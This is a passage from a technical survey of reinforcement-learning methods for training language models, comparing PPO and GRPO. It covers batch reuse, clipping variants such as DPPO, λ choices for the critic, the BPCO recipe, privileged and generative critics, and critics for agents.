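| Best Practice Critic Optimization (2026) | 1,024 | 4, of 256 responses | 1 | 4 |

The number of passes fell from four to one, but the number of gradient steps did not fall steadily. DAPO takes four times as many steps per batch as the 2019 code, and each step uses different responses.

A batch of 512 responses is much larger than a batch of 512 timesteps in control. Each response is a complete episode, whereas 512 timesteps cover about half of one full-length episode for a simulated robot. In the summarization reproduction, each response has up to 53 tokens and each token is an action, so the batch contains up to 27,136 actions.

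However, counting tokens exaggerates the size of the batch. Apart from the KL penalty, all the tokens in a response share one score, so those 27,136 actions provide only 512 outcomes to learn from. The gap is wider for long reasoning. If 8,192 responses averaged 5,000 tokens, the batch would have 41 million tokens, 13 times the number of timesteps in OpenAI Five's largest batch, but only 8,192 scores.

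### Why reuse fell

In control tasks, repeated passes over the same data reduced the amount of simulation needed, and a bad update did little harm to a policy that started out random. Generating text also takes a lot of compute, so reuse would still be preferable if compute were the only concern. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, report timings for a 30-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO on mathematics. With 1,024 responses per batch, each update took about 357 seconds overall, of which the gradient step took about 101. A second pass over the same responses would therefore have taken less than a third as long as an update on a fresh batch. Li and colleagues nevertheless made only one pass, with a single gradient step.

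The main argument against reusing a batch is that a second pass adds no new information about which responses are good. Suppose two ways of solving a problem each work half the time, and the policy tries each one twice. There is a 1 in 16 chance that the first succeeds both times and the second fails both times. One gradient step would then shift the policy slightly towards the first method, and a fresh batch would probably correct the mistake, but repeated passes over the same four responses would reinforce it.

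A pretrained model also has skills that the reward does not measure. If repeated updates on mathematics problems damage its writing, a reward based only on the final answer will not correct the damage.

Experiments support some caution about reusing data. Reuse slowed learning in Dota, and in He and colleagues' tests with language models, taking several gradient steps per batch sped up entropy collapse. Neither result separates the effect of overfitting from that of outdated data, because each additional step also changes the policy from the one that generated the batch. Many systems now generate new responses while the policy is still training, so some of the data is already out of date at the first step.

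### When clipping has an effect

At the first gradient step on a fresh batch, every probability ratio is 1, so the gradient of PPO's objective is

$$\nabla(\rho_t A_t) = A_t\, \rho_t\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = A_t\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

PPO's first gradient step on a new batch is an ordinary policy gradient step, because the policy has not yet changed and the probability ratio is 1. If training then discards the batch, clipping has no effect. The control experiments in *To Critic Or Not To Critic* use each batch for only one step, so clipping is inactive in them.

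With several minibatches, clipping can take effect from the second step. In InstructGPT, the first of the eight minibatches has ratios of 1. By the eighth, the policy has changed seven times but has not yet trained on that minibatch's responses, so their probabilities have changed only because all responses share the same parameters. On a second pass, the policy has already trained on the same tokens, so their probabilities have tended to move in the direction their advantages favour, which is the kind of movement clipping is designed to limit.

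Large training systems usually generate text with one program and compute gradients with another. Because of small differences in rounding and implementation, the two can assign different probabilities to the same token, even with identical parameters. If the denominator of PPO's probability ratio comes from the program that generated the text, some ratios differ from 1 even with a single update, before training has changed the parameters.

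Some systems avoid this by recomputing the old probabilities with the training program. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, found that this made training less stable. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve at least some of the time, so a sound method should reach nearly 100% accuracy. Methods with no limit on policy changes collapsed, even though learning rates for language models are very low. A method that measured changes from the recomputed probabilities also collapsed. A stable method collapsed too when the researchers changed only which probabilities it measured from, which is good evidence that the choice of denominator matters. Using the original probabilities also avoids the recomputation, which the researchers estimate saves about 25% of the training computation.

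### Rare and common tokens

PPO's ratio limit allows larger absolute changes for likely tokens than for unlikely ones, whether their probabilities rise or fall. With ε = 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.001 reaches the lower limit at 0.0008, after losing 0.0002. A token at 0.9 reaches it at 0.72, after losing 0.18, or 900 times as much. Large falls in the probability of likely tokens can quickly change what a model writes. A sequence of ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each has a 35% chance of appearing, but only a 4% chance if each falls to 0.72.

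One measure of how much a whole distribution has changed is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability:

$$D_{\text{TV}} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_a \big|\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s) - \pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)\big| = \frac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_{\text{old}}}\big[|\rho - 1|\big]$$

Multiplying and dividing each term by the old probability gives the second form. It shows that the distance depends on the average of |ρ − 1| over all the tokens the policy might have chosen, whereas PPO uses the value for the one token it sampled. That estimate is especially noisy for a large vocabulary with many rare tokens, because their ratios can be very large even when little probability has moved.

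Qi and colleagues' method, divergence proximal policy optimization (DPPO), replaces the ratio limit with a limit δ on the distance. Its objective is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t M_t\, \rho_t A_t\Big], \qquad M_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } D_t > \delta \text{ and the update would increase } |\rho_t - 1| \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

As in PPO, an update that moves a token back towards its old probability is always allowed. Computing the distance over the full vocabulary would take too much memory, so the simplest version of DPPO uses only the change in the sampled token's probability:

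$$D_t = \big|\pi_{\text{new}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\big|$$

The table compares the two limits, using δ = 0.1 as an example. Each range shows how far the token's probability can move before moving it further stops improving the objective.

| Old probability | PPO, ε = 0.2 | DPPO, δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0008 to 0.0012 | 0 to 0.101 |
| 0.9 | 0.72 to 1 | 0.8 to 1 |

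DPPO limits decreases in the common token's probability more tightly than PPO does, but it allows the rare token to become about 100 times as likely. This is risky if the rare token was a mistake in a response that happened to succeed. The simple distance can also miss changes among tokens that the policy did not sample. If two other tokens go from 0.5 and 0.4 to 0.1 and 0.8 while the sampled token stays at 0.1, the simple distance is zero but the full distance is 0.4. Qi and colleagues tested a version that also tracks the 20 most likely tokens, and it performed about as well as the simple version.

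### Evidence for DPPO

Qi and colleagues also tested the two sides of the problem separately. They first trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model using GRPO with DAPO's clipping limits. Most of the clipped tokens had a probability below 0.15. Removing the limits for tokens with a probability below 0.1 made learning substantially faster.

Removing only the upper limit for these rare tokens kept entropy high but did little to speed up learning. Removing only the lower limit made early learning much faster, but entropy then collapsed and performance fell. Removing both limits worked best. DAPO raises only the upper limit, so these results suggest that it addresses only part of the problem.

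The researchers also looked for the smallest restriction that would prevent the collapse on the 1,460 problems. They blocked updates only for tokens that were in unsuccessful responses and whose probability had fallen by at least 0.5. This stabilized training, but a threshold of 0.8 did not. At most 0.5% of updates reached the 0.5 threshold, so a very small share caused most of the instability. A likely explanation is that training damages what the model learned in pretraining when it strongly penalizes a token the model considers probable.

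In larger tests on mathematics, with models of up to 30 billion parameters, DPPO learned faster and more stably than GRPO with DAPO's limits. It also raised the reward faster than GRPO in two RLHF experiments with a learned reward model. In the later critic experiments by Qi, Zhou and Lee, PPO's reward collapsed with λ = 1, while DPPO remained stable. The results are consistent, but they come from largely the same researchers.

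The theory behind DPPO provides much weaker support. Qi and colleagues prove that a policy update improves the expected reward by at least the amount that a simplified objective predicts, minus a penalty of

$$2\,\xi\, T(T-1)\, D_{\max}^2$$

where ξ is the largest possible reward, *T* is the maximum response length, and *D*<sub>max</sub> is the largest distance at any token. For 1,000 tokens and a distance of 0.1, the penalty is about 20,000 times the largest reward, so the guarantee says nothing useful. They also prove a bound based on the average distance, which is tighter for long responses. But if the distances average 0.001 per token over 1,000 tokens, that penalty is still four times the largest reward. The case for DPPO therefore depends on the experiments.

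*Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL* (2026) identifies a remaining weakness in DPPO, which measures distance differently from PPO but still uses the sampled token's ratio to decide whether an update moves the policy further away. The distance over the whole vocabulary may be changing in the opposite direction. *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) treats PPO, DAPO and DPPO as special cases of one method that differ in how they define and estimate the distance between policies. In its experiments, performance was highly sensitive to both choices.

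### When larger batches help

If each response is used only once, larger batches are the main way to reduce noise in the gradient. Li and colleagues tested how far larger batches help on fixed hardware. A larger batch reduces training time only if it increases the number of responses processed per second by a larger factor than it increases the total number of responses needed.

Larger batches make generation more efficient. A GPU has to read the model's weights from memory to produce a token, but it can use the same read for many responses at once. In the GRPO experiments, collecting 2,048 responses took only 1.53 times as long as collecting 1,024. The gradient step took 2.06 times as long, because training already processes many tokens in parallel.

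The learning rate has to change with the batch size. When noise dominates, a gradient averaged over *B* responses has a typical size proportional to 1/√*B*. Adam divides by roughly this size, so with learning rate η the average progress per step is proportional to η√*B*. To learn as much from each response, a batch twice as large must make twice as much progress per step, which requires

$$\eta(B) = \eta_0 \sqrt{\frac{B}{B_0}}$$

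If the learning rate stayed the same, doubling the batch would increase progress per step by a factor of only 1.41, so training would need 41% more responses. The table shows Li and colleagues' results from training to a target accuracy of 77% on AIME 2024 and 2025, with eight responses per question.

| Responses per update | Learning rate (millionths) | Updates | Responses used | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
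| 512 | 0.71 | 200 | 102,400 | 13.56 |
| 1,024 | 1.00 | 120 | 122,880 | 11.90 |
| 2,048 | 1.41 | 60 | 122,880 | 9.54 |
| 4,096 | 2.00 | 30 | 122,880 | 8.77 |
| 8,192 | 2.83 | 15 | 122,880 | 8.42 |
| 16,384 | 4.00 | 12 | 196,608 | 14.68 |
| 32,768 | 5.66 | 6 | 196,608 | 14.00 |
| 2,048, learning rate not adjusted | 1.00 | 100 | 204,800 | 16.93 |

Increasing the batch size from 1,024 to 8,192 responses per update cut training time by 29% and left the total number of responses needed unchanged. With a batch of 16,384, training needed 60% more responses and took longer than with 1,024. Without the higher learning rate, a batch of 2,048 also took longer than 1,024.

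The pattern agrees with the theory of the gradient noise scale, in which larger batches stop helping once noise is no longer the main limit. The size of the gradient fell roughly as 1/√*B* up to batches of 8,192 responses and more slowly for the largest batches. The exact speed-ups are less certain because Li and colleagues measured accuracy only at widely spaced checkpoints, which explains why four runs have identical response counts. They also counted the adjusted run with 2,048 responses as reaching the target at 76.7%.

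PPO's limit was lower in their tests, which used a different model. Learning per response was similar for batches of 256 to 2,048 but changed at 4,096. The policy's gradient shrank as the batch grew, while the critic's barely changed and was much noisier. The best batch size may therefore differ between the policy and the critic.

These tests measured the time to reach a fixed accuracy, not the best accuracy that training could eventually reach. The 2025 ScaleRL study found that larger batches could also improve final performance, although the model learned more slowly at first.

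### Dividing a batch between questions and responses

A batch of 1,024 responses can contain 8 responses to each of 128 questions or 16 to each of 64. Li and colleagues found that these two batches produced similar learning curves, and that the same was true when they split 2,048 responses into groups of 8 or 16. They concluded that the total number of responses determines the effective batch size. But they tested only these two group sizes, filtered out questions that the model always or never solved, and counted only the responses that remained after discarding uninformative groups.

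Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, studied a much wider range, with up to 2,048 responses per question. They wrote the total number of responses generated during a run as

$$C = Q \times K \times M$$

where *Q* is the number of questions per batch, *K* is the number of responses per question, and *M* is the number of updates. Their experiments used three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and about 120,000 GPU-hours.

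With 32 questions per batch, the best group size *K* grew with the total budget and then levelled off. The model learned quickly at first with small groups but stopped improving sooner. Groups larger than 512 brought no further gain on easier questions, which the starting model solved 30–60% of the time. The best group size levelled off earlier on harder questions, which the starting model solved at most 6.25% of the time.

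Larger groups made the model more reliable on the easy set, at problems it could already solve, and more likely to find a rare correct answer on the hard set. For a question that a model solves 1% of the time, the chance that every response in the group is wrong falls from 85% with 16 responses to 0.6% with 512.

The number of questions per batch had little effect within a moderate range. When hardware limits the total batch size, Cheng and colleagues recommend more questions and smaller groups for short runs, and larger groups for long ones. They also found that, at 8,192 responses, scaling the learning rate with √*B* worked better than keeping it fixed or scaling it in proportion to *B*. They started from a rate of one millionth at 1,024 responses, as did Li and colleagues.

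Small batches can need other changes to the learning rate. In *Structure Over Scale* (2026), a constant rate caused immediate collapse with a batch size of 64, although earlier work had found constant rates stable with large batches. Gradually raising the rate at the start and then lowering it to 15% of its peak prevented the collapse. A critic can also reduce noise in small batches, which is one reason batch size affects the choice between PPO and GRPO.

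## Repairing the critic for long responses, 2025–2026

A critic reduces noise only if its predictions are reasonably accurate, and PPO's critics often failed on long reasoning responses. In 2025 several research groups traced part of the failure to λ = 0.95, the value that language-model developers had copied from robotics. These groups kept the critic but changed how they trained it.

### How the final reward fades

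When a response receives one score at the end and γ = 1, only the last residual contains that score. GAE multiplies this residual by λ<sup>n</sup> in the advantage of a token *n* steps earlier.

| λ | Weight 100 tokens before the end | 1,000 tokens before | 8,192 tokens before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.006 | Practically 0 | Practically 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.00004 | Practically 0 |
| 0.999 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.0003 |
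| 0.999888 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Giving distant rewards less weight did little harm to the walking robots in the GAE experiments, which earned a reward at every step, but it matters more for a mathematical solution, where the only reward comes at the end.

A low λ also weakens the critic's training, because the usual target is the advantage plus the old prediction. Suppose the critic predicts 0.5 at every position of a response that scores 1. Only the last residual is nonzero, and it equals 0.5. For a token 100 steps earlier, λ = 0.95 gives an advantage of 0.003 and a target of 0.503, so the critic learns almost nothing at that position. At λ = 1 the target is 1. Further training can raise the predictions at earlier tokens, but slowly, because each target depends mostly on the critic's predictions for the next 20 tokens or so.

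### Separate values of λ for the policy and the critic

*What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025) attributes PPO's failures on long chains of thought to this decay and the critic's poor initialization. Its method, VC-PPO, begins by warming up the critic. Without this step, the policy could lose its long reasoning pattern.

VC-PPO also uses one λ for the critic's targets and another for the policy's advantages, a technique called decoupled GAE. The critic uses λ = 1, so its target at every token is the response's actual score. That target is noisy but correct on average, and the critic can average out the noise over many responses. The policy can then use a lower λ, because a well-trained critic already carries information about the final score to the early tokens.

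VC-PPO did significantly better than ordinary PPO on tests of mathematics, programming and science, and ablations showed that both changes were important. Its advantage over critic-free methods is less clear. In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) trained an 8B model with several methods and averaged its accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks. VC-PPO learned faster than GRPO at first, but its final score was 50.4%, compared with 50.2% for GRPO.

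### A λ that depends on length

No single λ below 1 suits both a 100-token response and a 10,000-token one. *VAPO* (2025) therefore sets the policy's λ separately for each response, according to its length *L*:

$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha L}$$

The weights of all the later residuals add up to roughly 1/(1 − λ), or α*L*, so GAE looks ahead over a similar fraction of every response. The final residual's weight in the first token's advantage is

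$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{\alpha L}\right)^{L} \approx e^{-1/\alpha}$$

which hardly depends on length. With α = 0.4, λ is 0.9975 for 1,000 tokens and 0.99975 for 10,000, and the weight is about 8% in both cases.

VAPO combines this rule with VC-PPO's two changes, DAPO's higher clipping limit and token-averaged loss, and GRPO's practice of sampling several responses per question. Its results are therefore weak evidence about the λ rule alone. *TPPO* tested VAPO as a baseline on seven mathematics benchmarks. VAPO averaged 32.0% with a 4B model, compared with 34.6% for ordinary PPO, and the two methods were almost equal with an 8B model. The test limited training responses to 8,192 tokens, and VAPO may have needed different settings.

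Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026) give more direct evidence in *Le Critique* that a λ slightly below 1 can help. They compared λ = 1 with λ = 0.999888 on automatically generated reasoning puzzles of up to 8,192 tokens. The lower value significantly improved the reward with both kinds of critic they tested, though they ran only two seeds. They point out that earlier studies, including DeepSeek's comparison of 0.95 and 1, did not test the narrow range just below 1. Those studies show that 0.95 is too low for long responses, but not that 1 is best.

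### Plain PPO with λ = 1

*Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025) describes a simpler solution, which is to set γ = λ = 1 for both the policy and the critic. The critic's errors then cannot bias the gradient. The project used ordinary PPO, rule-based rewards and no KL penalty.

As Open-Reasoner-Zero trained, its responses grew longer and its accuracy improved, as in DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Starting from the same 32B base model as DeepSeek's version, it scored higher on AIME 2024, MATH-500 and a set of graduate-level science questions, in a tenth of the training steps. The two projects differed in more than the algorithm, and their training steps may have required different amounts of computation. But the result shows that PPO with a learned critic can produce long reasoning.

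Setting λ to 1 doesn't always make PPO stable. *Unlocking the Critic* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that entropy either collapsed or drifted upwards when PPO took between 2 and 16 gradient steps per batch. With one step per batch, training was stable for hundreds of steps. The paper concludes that the size and noise of the policy updates caused the instability, which developers had wrongly blamed on the critic.

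### Best Practice Critic Optimization

*Best Practice Critic Optimization* (BPCO; Qi et al., August 2026) kept four gradient steps per batch and changed other parts of PPO.

| Part | Common PPO implementations | BPCO |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on policy changes | Ratio of new to old probability | Difference between them (DPPO) |
| Critic's prediction | Any number | Within the range of possible rewards |
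| Critic's target | Same λ as the policy | Final score (λ = 1) |
| Policy's advantages | Whitened over the batch | Left as they are |
| Policy's λ | Fixed | Depends on response length |
| Critic's input | Same text as the policy | Can include a reference answer or grading rubric |

The researchers developed the recipe with the 1.5B model and the 1,460 solvable mathematics problems from the DPPO experiments. On these problems, a failure to reach nearly 100% accuracy points to a fault in the optimization. They added one change at a time, keeping the earlier ones, and tracked accuracy on AIME 2025, with 32 attempts per problem, to detect overfitting.

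DPPO was stable with λ = 1 but unstable with λ = 0.99. Qi and colleagues deliberately kept 0.99 for the next steps to test the critic.

**Bounded predictions.** A critic normally ends in a linear layer, which can output any number. If correct answers score 1 and wrong ones 0, the true value is a probability of success, so a prediction of 3 must be wrong. With λ below 1, such errors enter the advantages directly. A jump in the prediction from 0.5 to 3 would give one token a residual of 2.5, although no token can change the chance of success by more than 1. BPCO passes the layer's output *z* through a function that keeps it within the reward range:

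$$V = R_{\min} + (R_{\max} - R_{\min})\left(\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arctan z}{\pi}\right)$$

For rewards between 0 and 1, critic outputs of 0, 1 and 10 become predictions of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.97. Bounding the predictions removed the extreme values and allowed the training reward to approach 1.

**Monte Carlo targets.** Qi and colleagues next set λ = 1 for the critic's targets, as VC-PPO does, and left the policy's λ at 0.99. Training became faster and more stable. The change also revealed a flaw in explained variance, the usual measure of a critic's accuracy. With λ = 0.99 for the targets, explained variance quickly approached 1 while the policy was still unstable, because those targets consist largely of the critic's own earlier predictions, which it can easily match. Measured against the actual scores, explained variance was lower but meaningful.

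**Unnormalized advantages.** If 99% of the responses in a batch are correct and the critic predicts 0.99 for all of them, the advantages are +0.01 for correct responses and −0.99 for wrong ones, so there is little left to learn. Whitening divides these advantages by their standard deviation, about 0.1, which turns them into +0.1 and −9.95. It also magnifies any errors in the critic's predictions about tenfold. Without whitening, the training reward was similar but AIME accuracy was better.

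This conflicts with the advice in *REINFORCE++* to normalize over the whole batch. Qi and colleagues argue that updates should shrink as the policy approaches its best performance. Adam partly counteracts this, because it scales up gradients that stay small for many steps. That may be one reason the change brought only a modest gain in a later test on more problems, though the researchers attribute the modest gain to training that had not converged.

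With a fixed λ of 0.99, the policy fitted the training problems fastest, but its AIME accuracy fell after an early peak. With λ = 1, the policy avoided this decline but learned more slowly. VAPO's length-adaptive rule for λ, with α = 0.4, gave the best compromise.

### BPCO against Dr. GRPO

Qi and colleagues compared BPCO with Dr. GRPO, training both on the same number of responses. Dr. GRPO sampled 16 responses per question, while BPCO sampled one response to each of 16 times as many questions. They also tested a strong critic baseline that had Monte Carlo targets and a length-adaptive λ, but not BPCO's bounded predictions or unnormalized advantages. All three methods used DPPO for the policy, which isolates the effect of the advantage estimates.

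| Starting model and task | BPCO compared with Dr. GRPO | BPCO compared with the critic baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, 40,300 mathematics problems | Better | Better |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, mathematics | Better | Better; the baseline stopped improving on AIME after 100 steps |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, mathematics | About equal | Better |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, open-ended prompts scored against a rubric | Faster, with similar final results | Faster, with a slightly higher final reward |

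The results are good evidence that a critic can replace group sampling without losing accuracy. They don't show that this saves computation or memory, because the comparison leaves out what the critic uses. BPCO also requires a known range of rewards, which a checker provides but a typical reward model does not.

The larger number of different questions could have contributed to BPCO's lead. Cheng and colleagues found that the number of questions had little effect within a moderate range, but they tested this with GRPO-style groups, not single responses.

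### Critics with access to the answer

In OpenAI's Dactyl, the critic received simulator data that the robot hand's policy could not use. A language model's critic can similarly receive a reference answer that the policy does not see.

Extra information *z* leaves the expected policy gradient unchanged if it is independent of the next token, given the text so far:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[b(s_t, z)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)\big] = 0 \quad \text{if } y_t \text{ and } z \text{ are independent given } s_t$$

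The policy chooses its token without using *z*, the extra information given to the critic. If *z* doesn't depend on that choice either, the token's probabilities are the same for every value of *z*, and the baseline contributes zero to the expected gradient, as usual. A reference answer, a grading rubric, and the other responses to the same question all meet this condition, but the rest of the same response and the checker's verdict on it do not. At the extreme, a critic that received the response's own score would predict it perfectly, so every advantage would be zero and the policy would learn nothing.

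Venkatraman and colleagues note that this condition is sufficient but not necessary. It also guarantees an unbiased gradient only when λ = 1, as is the case with any imperfect critic.

In Dactyl, the critic's extra data included facts missing from the policy's inputs. A mathematics question already determines its answer, so a perfect critic could derive the answer and would gain nothing from receiving it. Real critics benefit because checking a partial solution against a known answer is easier than solving the problem.

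Venkatraman and colleagues tested privileged critics with a 4B model and λ = 1, comparing them with ordinary critics and a group-mean baseline like GRPO's.

| Task | Responses per question | Critic's extra input | Methods, from highest reward to lowest | GPUs without and with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning puzzles | 1 | Answer | Privileged, ordinary | Not tested without; 32 |
| Reasoning puzzles | 8 | Answer | Privileged, ordinary, group mean | 16; 32 |
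| Predicting program inputs and outputs | 4 | The other three responses and their scores | Privileged, group mean, ordinary | 24; 40 |
| Sudoku, one cell per turn | 4 | Solved grid | Privileged, group mean, ordinary | 32; 48 |

The gain over an ordinary critic was largest for Sudoku, where an ordinary critic would have to solve much of the puzzle to determine whether a move was right. The programming result is encouraging because the task needed no reference answer. However, critics added 16 GPUs to each run, and a developer could have used those GPUs to generate more responses instead.

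These comparisons use the reward on training tasks, so they cannot reveal overfitting. Qi and colleagues found overfitting on their set of 1,460 problems, where a critic with the reference answers made AIME accuracy rise faster but also peak and decline earlier. On 40,300 problems, giving the critic the answers improved AIME accuracy throughout the test. Official solutions helped modestly, even though only 7,300 of the problems had one. With rubric-based rewards, the critic's explained variance improved but the policy's performance did not. A privileged critic is therefore most useful when there are many hard problems, and risky when training repeats a small set.

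*Le Critique* also introduces TETHER, a safer way to add a critic to a system that already samples groups. Its baseline is a weighted average of the group's leave-one-out mean and the critic's prediction:

$$b_t = (1-w)\, b^{\text{LOO}} + w\, V(s_t)$$

The weight *w* starts at zero and moves towards the value that best predicted the scores in earlier batches. The current batch's scores don't affect the weight used for that batch, which keeps the gradient unbiased. TETHER beat the ordinary critic on all four tasks tested. It beat the group mean on two, matched it on one, and did worse on Sudoku.

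### Critics still miss changes within a response

In the 2024 VinePPO experiments, critics were near chance at choosing the best next step, despite their high explained variance. Two papers from September and October 2026, which share several researchers, found a similar weakness in newer models.

Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, call the problem value flattening. They estimated the true chance of success at 19 points in each of 64 responses by generating at least 128 continuations from each point. This chance often changed sharply between neighbouring points while the critic's predictions barely moved.

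*TPPO* measured only whether the critic correctly predicted a rise or fall in the chance of success. The critic's accuracy was 50.3% at the first checkpoint and 45.9% at the last, no better than random guessing. In one solution, a false claim lowered the chance of success by 0.992, but the critic's prediction rose by 0.036.

One proposed cause is the critic's loss. With λ = 1, every token in a response has the same target, *R*. If *v̄* is the average of the critic's predictions *v<sub>t</sub>* over the response and Var(*v*) is their variance, the loss splits into two parts:

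$$\text{average of } (R - v_t)^2 = (R - \bar{v})^2 + \text{Var}(v)$$

The second part penalizes any variation within the response. Predictions of 0.2 and 0.8 give a loss of 0.34 whether the response succeeds or fails, while two predictions of 0.5 give 0.25. With unlimited data, the true success rates would still have the lowest expected loss, because the critic could learn which changes matter from responses with different outcomes. But two long responses rarely share much of their text, so the critic has little evidence to offset the penalty on predictions that vary.

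Neighbouring tokens also produce nearly identical gradients, because their prefixes differ by only one token. SP³O therefore trains the critic at only three points in each response, 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through, and adds a fourth near the end of long responses. The critic's errors in predicting the true success rates were 11% to 36% lower at those three points.

Another test casts doubt on the explanation. Average accuracy was 36.6% with three randomly placed points, 37.6% with ordinary PPO, and 45.6% with the fixed points. Random points give roughly the same loss on average as using every token, so it makes sense that they performed similarly to ordinary PPO. The benefit therefore comes from the fixed, widely spaced positions and not simply from penalizing fewer predictions.

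TPPO changes how the critic builds its predictions. Write logit *V* for log(*V*/(1 − *V*)), the logarithm of the odds of success. By Bayes' rule, each new token *y<sub>t</sub>* changes it by

$$\text{logit}\, V(s_{t+1}) - \text{logit}\, V(s_t) = \log \frac{P(y_t \mid s_t, \text{success})}{P(y_t \mid s_t, \text{failure})}$$

For example, if success and failure are equally likely and the next token is three times as common in successful continuations, the odds of success rise from 1:1 to 3:1, and the chance of success rises from 50% to 75%. TPPO's critic outputs one number per token, adds up the numbers so far, and converts the sum into a probability of success. It trains on the same final scores as an ordinary critic.

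The table gives average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks.

| Study and starting model | PPO | GRPO | Modified critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| SP³O, Qwen3-4B-Base | 37.6% | 39.3% | 45.6% |
| SP³O, Qwen3-8B-Base | 48.5% | 47.9% | 50.5% |
| TPPO, Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.6% | 35.4% | 41.6% |
| TPPO, Qwen3-8B-Base | 37.5% | 38.5% | 45.9% |

Both methods beat PPO and GRPO in every row. But PPO's score with the 8B model differs by 11 points between the studies, which used different training problems and evaluation settings. That difference is larger than either method's gain, so the size of the gains may depend heavily on the setup.

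It is also uncertain whether TPPO works by assigning credit to the right steps. When the researchers trained different critics on the same fixed policy, TPPO's critic predicted rises and falls with 52.7% accuracy, only 2 points better than an ordinary critic with the same loss. Some of TPPO's improvement probably comes from keeping predictions between 0 and 1, as in BPCO. In an ablation, an ordinary critic with this restriction and TPPO's loss improved on standard PPO but did not match TPPO.

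*Unlocking the Critic* gives a more favourable picture of what critics learn. The researchers trained a critic for 800 steps and tested how often it ranked a successful attempt above a failed one at the same problem. At 256 tokens into the attempts, it could tell easy problems from hard ones but was near chance at ranking attempts. At 4,096 tokens, it ranked them correctly 84% of the time. This is consistent with the other two papers, because a critic can recognize that a long solution is going well without identifying the step that determined the outcome.

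The researchers also froze this critic and used its final prediction as the reward, without an answer checker. The critic gave longer responses lower scores even when they were equally correct, and a policy trained on the raw prediction stopped reasoning. After the researchers corrected for length and converted the prediction to pass or fail, the policy matched one trained with ordinary PPO. Training the critic had required about 560,000 checked responses.

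### Critics that reason before they answer

Shan and colleagues argue that an ordinary critic can't do enough computation to judge a partial solution, because it makes its prediction in a single pass through the network. They trained critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict the success of a fixed policy. The larger critics were no more accurate, and results varied widely between random seeds. This conflicts with Liu and colleagues' study of small critics, in which larger critics gave steadily better policies. However, Shan and colleagues measured the critic's prediction error, while Liu and colleagues measured the policy's final accuracy.

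The generative critic writes an analysis of the partial solution, then gives a score from 0 to 10, which is converted to a prediction *v* between 0 and 1. It is trained by reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 − (*R* − *v*)², where *R* is the actual outcome. This reward is highest on average when *v* equals the true chance of success. The critic's prompt includes the policy's size and recent average score, since a stronger model is more likely to complete the same partial solution correctly. GPT-5, without training for this task, had more than twice the squared error of the 8B critic.

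Generative critics became more accurate with size. The generative critic picked the best of eight possible next steps 33% of the time, compared with 20% for an ordinary critic and 12.5% for chance. The final policy averaged 51.9% on the six benchmarks, compared with 50.4% for VC-PPO. Each training iteration took about 2.1 times the computation of ordinary PPO, which is a lot for 1.5 points. But the gap was still growing late in training, so longer runs might justify the extra computation.

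### Critics for agents

Agent sessions strengthen the practical case for a critic because their lengths vary so much. A group-based method must wait for the slowest session in each group while the faster ones become outdated. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces SAO, which generates one session per prompt, uses a critic for the baseline, and continues generating while the policy trains. The critic trains more often than the policy to keep up with its changes, and the critic's attention layers are frozen.

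SAO also adapts GAE to tool use. A tool's reply can contain thousands of tokens that the policy did not generate. If each one counted as a step, λ would shrink the weight of everything after the reply. SAO skips these tokens, so the policy's last token before the reply and first token after it count as consecutive steps.

*Li²SAO* (2026), which extends SAO, reports that SAO needed extensive critic pretraining and that inaccurate early predictions were a major bottleneck. Qi and colleagues needed much less preparation in their mathematics experiments. They found no benefit from warm-up on their small problem set and used only 15 iterations of it in their larger tests.

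## PPO and GRPO compared on control tasks and language models

Most papers on fixing PPO's critic compare the fixed version with GRPO at one batch size, often only on mathematics. Other researchers have tested GRPO on simulated robots and games, where it is practical to vary the batch size, task length and baseline. Their results, and later tests on language models, suggest that a critic helps most when each update uses few rollouts and the task is long.

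### GRPO without prompts

GRPO compares several responses to the same prompt, but a control task has no prompt, and its episodes usually start from slightly different random states. *Learning Without Critics?* (de Oliveira, Frujeri and colleagues, 2025) used eight episodes that ran in parallel as a group, and gave every action in an episode the same advantage, as GRPO does for text. Its experiments covered CartPole, two other classic control problems and two simulated robots, with 1 million training steps and ten seeds for each setting.

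PPO did much better than GRPO on every task except CartPole. GRPO did about as well as methods with simpler baselines, such as the average return of the batch. On CartPole, PPO often reached the maximum score and then deteriorated, probably because it made too many updates. The researchers had not tuned PPO to prevent this.

Without discounting (γ = 1), no critic-free method learned anything useful on HalfCheetah, the only task without early termination. In a task like CartPole, a bad policy soon drops the pole and gets a clearly lower return. Every HalfCheetah episode runs to the time limit, so the return adds up rewards from good and bad actions over the whole episode. GRPO did best on HalfCheetah with γ = 0.9.

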